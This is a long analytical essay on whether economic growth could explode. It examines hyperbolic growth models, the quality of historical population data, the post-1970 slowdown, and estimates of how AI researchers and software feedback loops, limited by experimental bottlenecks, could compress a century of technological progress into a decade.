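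The value 0.55 comes from David Roodman, an economist then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, had concluded that for most of history the growth rate of population was proportional to its level, which corresponds to a *b* of 1. His regression on data up to 1960 gave 1.22. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, switched from population to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward. He hoped the randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

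*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes thousands of simulated economic histories that start in the Neolithic. The timing of an explosion in output depended heavily on luck. Of twenty plotted histories, one exploded by 3000 BC and others still hadn't by AD 5000. But when the simulations started from actual output in 2019, the median explosion came in 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range for that median of 16 years either way, and the chance that output would never explode was about one in 10^69.

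That range, from 2031 to 2063, reflects only how imprecisely the fit estimates the median. It leaves out how widely random shocks would scatter explosion dates around the median, and the possibility that the equation is wrong, which is by far the largest uncertainty. The range is therefore much too narrow to serve as a forecast, and Roodman doesn't offer it as one. He reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse.

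Since output can't be infinite, the equation must fail before the date it gives, and Roodman suggests that it omits two things. It treats innovation as infinitely small steps that reach the whole world at once, whereas real inventions take time to spread. It also leaves out natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed. A model in which output goes to infinity is therefore compatible with a period of very fast growth, a plateau, or ruin, and it can't be used to predict which would follow.

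### More people, more ideas, more people

Economists have an explanation for the hyperbolic curve, which makes it more than a coincidence. Everyone can use an idea at once, so a thousand farmers who can't share one plow can all copy a better design. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people gets twice as many inventions, and each invention can benefit everyone.

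Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until it reaches the largest number of people that technology can feed. In a simplified version, population stays proportional to technology, because any surplus of food soon leads to more people. Each person produces ideas at a fixed rate, and each idea improves technology by a fixed percentage, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Population grows at the same rate as technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation with *b* equal to 1.

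If each improvement makes the next one harder, *b* is lower. But it can stay above zero because the number of people looking for ideas keeps rising, and then growth still accelerates. So the finding that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't by itself refute the model.

Roodman illustrates the same feedback loop using economic output. Suppose an economy with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Doubling the labor, capital and skills doubles output, as adding a second copy of the world would. Doubling technology too raises output to four. If people reinvest at the same rate, each input now grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. All the inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because output feeds back into every input, including technology. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this only by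 assuming that labor and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output.

Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. There are few such cases, and isolated places differ in soil and climate as well as population, but this comparison tests the mechanism more directly than fitting a curve to a single series of world data.

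The loop works only if extra output leads to extra people, and in the twentieth century extra output stopped having that effect. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Richer families chose to have fewer children and to spend more on each. In the United States, population growth slowed over a much longer period, from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Kremer's regression ends in 1960, just before the worldwide fall in fertility.

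Once that link fails, the theory no longer predicts acceleration. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that in the most plausible models, where new ideas take more and more effort, even steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. A rich society can still put a larger share of its people into research, but no share can exceed 100 percent. (Machines that did research could restore the link, because output can buy more machines.)

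### How much of the record is guesswork

The case for accelerating growth assumes that we know roughly how many people were alive in times as distant as 5000 BC. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the data and found very little empirical support for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

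Most of the other ancient figures go back to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls many of their estimates little more than guesses and notes that they often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. Estimates of economic growth based on those populations therefore partly reflect what McEvedy and Jones already believed about that growth.

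The datasets are also not independent of one another. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on the *Atlas* for everything before 1500, as Kremer did for most of his series. Hanson took most of his output series from the economist Brad DeLong, who had built it from the population figures that Kremer used. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". The eras and the smooth curve are therefore both fitted to largely the same guesses.

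Even taken at face value, the guesses don't show a smooth acceleration. The table gives doubling times calculated from the population series that Kremer used. The figures before 1500 are those listed in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999), and the figures from 1500 on come from DeLong (1998).

| Period | World population (millions) | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 to 7 | 7,400 years |
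| 4000–500 BC | 7 to 100 | 910 years |
| 500 BC–AD 600 | 100 to 200 | 1,100 years |
| 600–1500 | 200 to 425 | 830 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 330 years |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 140 years |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 94 years |
| 1950–1998 | 2,500 to 6,000 | 38 years |

Between 4000 BC and 1500, population grew sixtyfold. If growth had been proportional to population, the growth rate should have risen sixtyfold too, and even a *b* of 0.55 implies a tenfold rise. In these figures, the growth rate hardly rose, and population doubled about every 930 years throughout the period. That is close to Hanson's 909 years for the farming era, but the two estimates aren't independent because his series draws on the same sources. After 1500, doubling times fall in every row.

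Garfinkel found much the same with a regression. Using only data up to 1700, he estimated *b* at between about −0.2 and 0.5, so he could rule out a growth rate proportional to population but couldn't distinguish mild acceleration from none. A regression on the entire record gives a positive *b*, but it would even if the growth rate had jumped only once, around the Industrial Revolution. He thinks a single jump fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. If he's right, the past gives less reason to expect another explosion in growth.

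Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on the post. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy. But if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. No plausible error in the data is that large, so growth must have sped up at some point after 10,000 BC. He also thought that continuous acceleration fits the period after 1500, which has the best data, well, while three separate exponentials fit it terribly. The three exponentials have more adjustable numbers and so ought to fit better, and he saw no reason to prefer them just because of a popular belief that the two revolutions were sharp breaks.

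His argument about the 13,000-fold growth is sound, though in the table, that early speed-up comes around the spread of agriculture, where Hanson's model also has one. The period after 1500 is harder to judge. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same falling doubling times, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas boosted the Old World just as the transition began. He also listed differences between farming and industrial societies. For example, farming societies depended on plants and animals for energy and had almost no organized research. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden break less likely, unless something made them all change together.

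Roodman, in a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, complained that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *b* equals 1, when any value above zero leads to infinity. He also thought Garfinkel had dismissed Kremer's regression too quickly, because Kremer had checked whether the errors in his model looked random, as they should if the curve has the right shape. But he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, partly because his own model had failed a test. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The next two data points, for 1870 and 1913, were also unlikely under the model, even though he had refitted it each time with all the earlier data. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern.

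He didn't think this made the future any less extreme. If growth comes in episodes and each new era is over a hundred times faster than the last, then in the era after Hanson's two-week doublings, output would double in a matter of hours, and that era would arrive soon after. If the sequence of eras never stopped, output would also reach infinity in finite time. The only way to avoid that conclusion is to view the industrial break as a single event with nothing similar to follow, and two or three transitions are too few to show whether there will be another.

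### The slowdown since 1970

The data for recent decades are far better, and they show no acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth fell well behind the hyperbolic trend during the twentieth century and has slowed over the last fifty years. The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electricity, the combustion engine and other great inventions of the late nineteenth century raised productivity quickly in the richest countries until about 1970. Productivity has grown more slowly since then, apart from a spurt around the turn of the millennium that he credits to computers and the Internet. American output per head has grown by an average of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration.

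Recent growth fits the smooth curve poorly. For an explosion in 2047 with *b* at 0.55, the formula for the time left requires the economy to have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It had averaged only 3.7 percent since 2000, and much of that came from poorer countries such as China catching up, which can't continue indefinitely. Roodman reports that all four of his data points since 1990 fell below the curve.

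He replies that earlier slowdowns in history each ended in a burst of innovation. The population table gives him some support, since it shows nearly six doublings in a row without clear acceleration, while the world economy has doubled only about three times since 1970. But a curve that allows for pauses that long is little use for predicting anything within a lifetime.

Hanson's eras fit the slowdown better, because growth within an era should be steady. But his own three-mode version predicts faster growth than has occurred. In it, industry draws level with farming in 2020, when growth should be about halfway between the farming rate, which is close to zero, and the full industrial rate of almost 12 percent. That is a little under 6 percent a year, or a doubling about every twelve and a half years, whereas the latest doubling took 19. The slowdown best fits a looser version, in which the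 Industrial Revolution raised growth to a new level where it has roughly stayed. That version doesn't predict whether or when another transition will come.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* suggests a fallback for people who trust neither model. Growth has sped up a great deal over history, for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be overconfident to rule out another large increase. This is a sensible minimum position, but it supports only a modest probability of such an increase and doesn't help predict when it would happen.

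The slowdown is much weaker evidence against the explanation for the curve than against the curve itself. If growth accelerated because output produced people and people produced ideas, it should have stopped accelerating once richer people began to have fewer children, and it did. But the timing doesn't prove this mechanism, because the slowdown also fits Gordon's account, in which the great inventions could happen only once, whatever the birth rate. A large increase in the number of researchers would now speed growth up again if the shortage is of people to find ideas, but would achieve much less if, as in Gordon's account, the best ideas are already gone.

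## Could machine researchers fit a century of progress into a decade?

Machines could supply the extra researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of Forethought, conclude that a century of technological progress in less than ten years is more likely than not. The ten years would begin soon after AI systems match human researchers, whenever that is, and the forecast assumes that nobody agrees to slow AI down.

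Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while that of AI systems has been growing about 25-fold a year. Once the two are equal, the total will grow at close to the AI rate. Each extra researcher adds less to progress than the one before, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect so many that progress would still speed up more than tenfold. Unlike Bostrom's talk, their paper gives a number for nearly every step, so readers can check each one.

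### Where the 25-fold growth comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. They estimate its growth from two trends. First, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. When GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, it cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Less than three years later, a model with better test scores cost about four cents per million. Second, the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If each copy needs a tenth as much computing power and companies have 2.5 times as much, they can run 25 times as many copies.

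They describe this as 600 times as fast as the growth in human effort, which is true of the yearly percentages (2,400 against 4). Doubling times give a better sense of the gap. AI effort growing 25-fold a year doubles every 11 weeks, while human effort growing 4 percent a year doubles about every 18 years, so by this measure the AI rate is roughly 80 times as fast.

A made-up example shows how suddenly total research effort would grow, with very little warning for anyone who watched only the total. Suppose that people contribute 100 units of effort and AI systems contribute 4, and that the total grew by only about 8 percent in the past year. A year from now, people contribute 104 units and AI systems 100, so the total has nearly doubled. It passes 2,600 the year after that and 62,000 a year later.

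The tenfold fall in running costs is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of the same ability. Effective training compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better training methods. But one of the two studies they cite implies that halving the cost takes a fourfold increase. In that case, a tenfold yearly rise in effective training compute would cut running costs only about threefold, and AI effort would grow about eightfold a year. Actual prices support the tenfold fall, although prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins.

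The argument also depends on AI systems becoming good enough at research, since copying a model that can't do research adds nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI systems will probably match humanity's research effort within two decades. The change could be abrupt. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading AI company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if systems with expert ability need no more computing power than today's. The world has roughly ten million human researchers.

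### The same rates in 2026

Newer estimates broadly support the growth rates from 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures. The total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the 2.5-fold that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed for computing power to run models. Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient range from threefold a year, for the main stage of training alone, to tenfold for the whole process. Multiplying those gains by the growth in chips gives combined growth of 10- to 33-fold a year, a range that includes the original 25-fold estimate.

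A more pessimistic study in the collection estimates that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Even 1.5 times 3.3 is about fivefold a year, the rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario.

These products are rough because they assume that running models becomes more efficient at the same rate as training them. They also leave out the share of computing power that goes to research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models that do research, or how fast that spending grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the share stays constant. AI research effort would grow faster than the number of copies if companies shifted chips from customers to research, and more slowly if customers outbid the researchers.

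### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Twice the research effort doesn't bring twice the progress. Economists describe the relationship with an idea production function, a formula for how much new technology a given amount of research yields. Let *A* be the level of technology, which economists measure by how much the economy produces from the same inputs, and let *R* be research effort. The version that MacAskill and Moorhouse use is:

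growth rate of *A* = cR^λ A^(−β)

The constant *c* only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is less than 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers get in one another's way, for instance by making the same discovery twice. Economists call this "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers speed up progress only about 32-fold.

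The exponent β (beta) describes how research gets harder as technology advances. Economists call this effect "fishing out" because people tend to find the easy ideas first, as anglers take the easy fish from a pond. With the paper's values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, each time technology doubles, it takes about nine times as much research effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

These values come from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the paper, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Each researcher therefore contributed about a twentieth as much to growth in 2020 as in 1930. The pattern also holds within single fields, including agriculture and drug development. In computer chips, the industry has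 needed more and more research to keep Moore's law going.

The historical record can't separate the two kinds of diminishing returns, because in both, research effort rises while growth stays the same. If λ is 1, the record implies a β of 3.1, and if λ is 0.75, it implies 2.4. The ratio of λ to β is between 0.31 and 0.32 in both cases, so the data determine the ratio but not λ. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, one earlier study gives some evidence that λ is above 0.5, and another suggests that about half of the apparent toe-stepping occurred because research drew in less able people as it expanded, which lowered the average. Copies of a good AI model would not get worse as their number grew, so λ might be closer to 1 for machines than for people.

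### How much research a century takes

Multiplying both sides of the formula by βA^β turns it into a statement about A^β:

d(A^β)/dt = βcR^λ

Each year, A^β gains an amount that depends only on that year's research effort. Suppose that effort has long been growing at a steady rate *n*. Then A^β grows at the rate λn, and a century multiplies it by e^(100λn). If effort grows at a faster rate *g* from now on, ten years multiply A^β by

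1 + n(e^(10λg) − 1)/g

A decade contains a century of progress when these two numbers are equal. Neither depends on β, because fishing out slows progress in both the old century and the new decade. The answer depends on λ, which is the number we can learn least about from history.

The table gives solutions to the equation for three values of λ, with *n* at 4 percent. The last column shows how many years of progress at the old pace would fit into a decade if research effort rose ten-million-fold. The figures are this report's own calculations, not the paper's.

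| λ | Effect of doubling the researchers | Rise in effort for a century in a decade | Progress from a ten-million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as fast | about 900-fold | 310 years |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times as fast | about 2,700-fold | 280 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | about 27,000-fold | 220 years |

Research effort that grows 4 percent a year rises about 50-fold over an ordinary century. Fitting the same progress into a decade requires a much larger rise, because each level of effort has only a tenth of the time to produce results and toe-stepping wastes part of any effort added to compensate.

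MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a rise in effort of 600-fold or more would be enough, but that is low for their own λ of 0.75. Their footnote assumes that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, which immediately makes progress ten times as fast, and then grows by 40 percent a year. That rate is slightly too low. To keep progress ten times as fast, effort has to grow as much in ten years as it would have in a hundred, which is about 50-fold, and ten years at 40 percent give only 29-fold. Using the 50-fold figure raises the total to about 1,100-fold. Nobody expects effort to jump in a day, and replacing the jump with steady growth raises the total to the 2,700-fold in the table.

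They add that, by a numerical check, effort would need to double about once a year. The formula above gives a somewhat higher rate, about 120 percent a year, and doubling every year yields about 80 years of progress instead of 100. They expect effort to rise far more than a thousandfold, so these corrections matter little.

### What a ten-million-fold rise would yield

In the conservative scenario, AI systems match human researchers just as the largest training runs stop growing for lack of electricity, and they don't speed up AI research. The computing power for running models still doubles every year, so it grows a thousandfold over the decade. Efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, or about ten-thousandfold over the decade, which brings the combined increase to ten-million-fold. A later passage of the paper puts the lower end of the range at "ten billion-fold", but this is a slip, because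 it is a thousand times the figure in the paper's table.

At 4 percent a year, human research effort would take about 410 years to grow ten-million-fold. Squeezing the same growth into a decade would yield fewer than 410 years of progress, because technology depends on research accumulated over time and lags behind a sudden rise in effort. With λ at 0.75, the lag reduces the figure to about 280 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated it numerically and got slightly over 300 years, with technology about 50 times as advanced at the end of the decade as at the start.

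The next table, also a fresh calculation, shows how much the result depends on their growth rates. It keeps λ at 0.75.

| What happens in the decade | Rise in research effort | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles yearly, models get no more efficient | 1,000-fold | 80 |
| Efficient training lowers running costs only by the weaker rule | 100,000-fold | 175 |
| The paper's conservative scenario | 10 million-fold | 280 |
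| The "ten billion-fold" slip | 10 billion-fold | 440 |
| The paper's aggressive scenario | 100 trillion-fold | 660 |

The top row matters because even the conservative scenario optimistically assumes that efficiency keeps improving 2.5-fold a year for ten years after training runs have stopped growing. In the past, efficiency and the size of training runs have grown together, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has depended on ever more computing power. The web edition of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also concedes that larger training runs may bring diminishing gains. But even if efficiency stopped improving, the formula would still put 80 years of progress into the decade. Errors in the growth rates are therefore unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

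The bottom row shows that going from the conservative to the aggressive scenario multiplies effort by another ten million but only a little more than doubles the years of progress. To fit a thousand years of progress into the decade, effort would have to rise by a factor of about 10^20. On this formula, the developments that Bostrom says "once seemed millennia away" would not arrive within ten years of the transition, even in the aggressive scenario.

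A more serious doubt concerns the formula itself. With λ at 0.75, every tenfold rise in effort makes research 5.6 times as fast, however many researchers are already at work. The evidence for this comes from a period in which effort rose about 20-fold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the formula to a ten-million-fold rise. In a footnote, they try an alternative suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which each tenfold rise in effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. This would fit a world where researchers share out the easily divided tasks first, then wait for experiments that must happen one after another.

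In this version, a ten-million-fold rise in research effort raises technological growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, or 13 times the old rate, but only by the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, the average over the decade is about seven times the old rate, which gives about 70 years of progress rather than a century. This version also doesn't account for fishing out, which would lower the figure further. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in a footnote that on these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear", which is probably the most important qualification in the paper.

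Their main text allows more simply for slow experiments and scarce equipment, by rounding the required rise in effort up to 1,000-fold and then multiplying it by ten, to 10,000-fold. They consider this margin ample because even the conservative scenario gives a rise a thousand times larger. Whether a factor of ten is enough depends on how research works in laboratories and clinics, which can't be determined from AI growth rates.

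In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more modest version, the "compressed 21st century", which centers on biology and medicine. His claim is narrower than MacAskill and Moorhouse's but in one respect harder to satisfy, because it requires compression in a field that depends on slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse average progress over all fields, so they could be right even if medicine made no progress while mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced rapidly. They name drug development as a field where progress would be "less explosive".

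### When AI systems improve AI software

The aggressive scenario requires a software feedback loop that runs without added hardware, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved software yields better AI systems. This is the modern form of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

Bostrom turned Good's argument into a formula in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. The rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a system did most of the work of improving itself, optimization power would rise along with its intelligence. The increase would then accelerate unless recalcitrance rose at least as fast. The idea production function has the same structure, with R^λ in place of optimization power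 and A^β in place of recalcitrance. Bostrom didn't estimate either from data, so his formula can't show which would rise faster.

Bostrom suggested several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. For example, a system that had just learned to read as well as a person could quickly absorb everything on the Internet, and a project that had used little hardware could buy much more. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, doubted that such easy gains would still be available by then. A system would probably have read most of the Internet while learning to read well, and its developers would already have bought more hardware if it was cheap and useful. Bostrom also thought that one last insight might suddenly make everything else work. Grace agreed this could happen but thought it rarely did on a large scale, and she saw no special reason to expect it with intelligence.

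Grace was right about reading. Developers trained language models on vast amounts of Internet text long before the models could do research, and Chan and colleagues now expect that after 2028 the supply of such text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. This removes one reason to expect a sudden leap, but the loop could still be strong if better algorithms are easy to find.

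The feedback loop can stall even if AI systems help to build better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which saved researchers trips to the library. Some of those researchers presumably worked for Xerox, so the machine helped a little with designing the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost at once. Similarly, the first automated researchers might double the performance of the next generation, which might then achieve only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on until progress stalled.

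The loop can keep going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software, because better software supplies the next doubling of effort. Chan and colleagues call the number of software doublings per doubling of effort the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the idea production function, *r* equals λ divided by β. For technology as a whole that is about 0.3, far too low for new ideas to sustain an acceleration by themselves.

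AI software seems to respond much better to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high after AI systems had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Several of these researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so they know the research well but have a stake in how people see it.

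The estimates of *r* may be too high for a feedback loop that runs on software alone, where the number of chips stays fixed. They come from a period in which human researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments, and some of the progress may have come from that added power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Skeptics say they can't, because someone eventually has to test each idea in an experiment that uses a lot of it. The paper's data are inconclusive. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the loop roughly even odds of accelerating progress, which seems reasonable when the estimates are above 1 but there is so much doubt about what they measure.

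They also ask how far it could go. They roughly estimate that training a model as capable as a person might take 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in growing up. This assumes that training such a model would take about 10^29 operations, which was a guess about a future model. If the guess is right, training could become much more efficient, and they think the ultimate limit lies well beyond the efficiency of the brain. They suppose that the loop could increase effective training compute by a further factor of a million within a decade.

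Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt to measure the loop while people still do much of the work. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. By their calculation, an acceleration could sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents came into use, and that it has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it depends on engineers' accounts of their own productivity.

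Nine percent is 60 percent of the threshold, so one doubling of software performance from a cause outside the feedback loop would lead to a further 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, for a total of 2.5 doublings. AI systems can therefore make AI progress much faster without setting off an explosion. This estimate doesn't contradict the figures for *r*, which apply once AI systems do all the research.

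AI researchers have been divided on the question for years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked them about an argument very close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's, that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent put the chance that this was broadly correct at 41 to 60 percent. The median respondent also gave a 20 percent chance that explosive progress worldwide would come within two years of machines that outperform people at every task, and an 80 percent chance that it would come within thirty years. Surveys since 2016 had produced nearly identical answers. Most of these researchers have no special knowledge of economic growth, but their answers suggest that many of them took compression seriously and expected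 it to take longer than a few years.

Even a loop above the threshold might not last. Suppose a model needs two processes that each account for half of its computing costs, and AI systems can improve only one. Almost eliminating the cost of that process would nearly double overall efficiency, but nearly all the remaining cost would then come from the process that AI systems can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely because AI systems will probably be better at some parts of the work than at others.

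They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. A test can show within minutes whether a faster algorithm works, so AI systems can learn from millions of attempts. Few other fields produce such quick and clear results. The software feedback loop could therefore make AI systems extraordinarily good at AI research while other technologies advanced much more slowly. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require the gains to spread to those technologies too.

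## What could keep progress from being compressed?

Extra thinking often can't make up for a lack of equipment or time. A million more theorists can't replace a particle accelerator, and researchers testing a heart drug have to wait to see which patients have heart attacks. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends on treating research effort as a single quantity, so that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of anything else.

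### Tasks that stay slow

Economists call a task that holds back all the others a weak link. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built weak links into a model of how researchers produce ideas. In a simplified version, a project has *n* tasks with speeds x₁ to xₙ, and the speed of the whole project is a special kind of average:

speed = [(x₁^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

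The exponent ρ (rho) determines how far extra speed in one task makes up for slowness in another. If ρ were 1, the formula would give the ordinary average, so two tasks with speeds of 1 and 1,000,000 would average about 500,000. With ρ at −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is just under 2 for the same two tasks. Speeding up the faster task even more would barely raise that average.

A ρ of −1 describes tasks that follow one another, so their times add up. Suppose a ten-year project includes two years of work that nobody can shorten. If machines do the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 years. Even if they do it instantly, the project still takes two years, so it can go at most five times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the time is fixed and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) times as fast,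 which cannot exceed 1/*f*.

| Share of time that stays fixed | Gain if the rest is 10 times as fast | Gain if the rest is 100 times as fast | Gain if the rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Compressing progress tenfold is therefore possible only if less than a tenth of the time is fixed. But this limit applies only when each project needs the results of the last. Independent projects can run in parallel, so a thousand teams that each need two years will produce a thousand results every two years, and Amdahl's law doesn't limit the number of teams.

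Money also differs from time because a laboratory can spend what it saves on the remaining tasks. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) allows for this, which makes the ceiling much higher. Suppose tasks that take up 80 percent of a budget become free. With ρ at −1, that alone gives a fivefold gain. The laboratory can then spend five times as much on the remaining tasks, which raises the gain to 25-fold. The extra spending helps if more staff or equipment would speed up those tasks, but a five-year follow-up takes five years whatever the budget.

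Jones starts with laboratories that spend a third of their money on machines, buildings and materials. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. It helps much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table applies his formula, again with ρ at −1 and infinitely capable AI:

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up |
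|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks, however capable it is. Even these ceilings are generous, because they assume that all the work machines do in a laboratory, including that of microscopes and centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive. If only half of the non-human inputs became infinitely productive, the 2.25 in the top row would fall to 1.44.

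Some evidence supports the value of −1. An earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the exponent in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. But the study compared teams of people. It shows that a brilliant colleague only partly makes up for a weak one, which doesn't quite establish that even a very capable machine can't make up for missing experiments.

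Charles Jones gives the most recent general version of the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. His main historical comparison, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. American growth also stayed close to its usual rate after electrification, antibiotics and the Internet.

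Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what the whole economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only 2 percent bigger. Thinking work that a person could do remotely might be a third of GDP. Making machines infinitely good at all of it would raise output by about 19 percent with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. The gain would be 50 percent with σ at 0.5, 238 percent at 0.75, and unlimited at 1. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists have estimated only for past tasks and machines.

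Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two camps disagree largely because economists take weak links so seriously. Optimists can accept the arithmetic above and still dispute which tasks will stay slow. The computers of the last fifty years couldn't choose the matrix, but the conditional claim is about machines that can. If machines do research better than people, the weak links that involve only thinking disappear by assumption. A machine might also find a way around a slow step, while Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks that are all essential. These are good replies to the comparison with past computers, but the steps that involve waiting or building remain.

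### Experiments, trials and equipment

Benjamin Jones lists the steps in developing a cancer drug. Researchers identify a mutation that drives the cancer and work out the structure and function of the protein involved. Then they look for a compound that disrupts the protein without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Machines could do much of the early work quickly, but the length of human trials depends on how fast tumors grow and how long patients live. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and human trials take six of them, doing everything else instantly would only halve the total.

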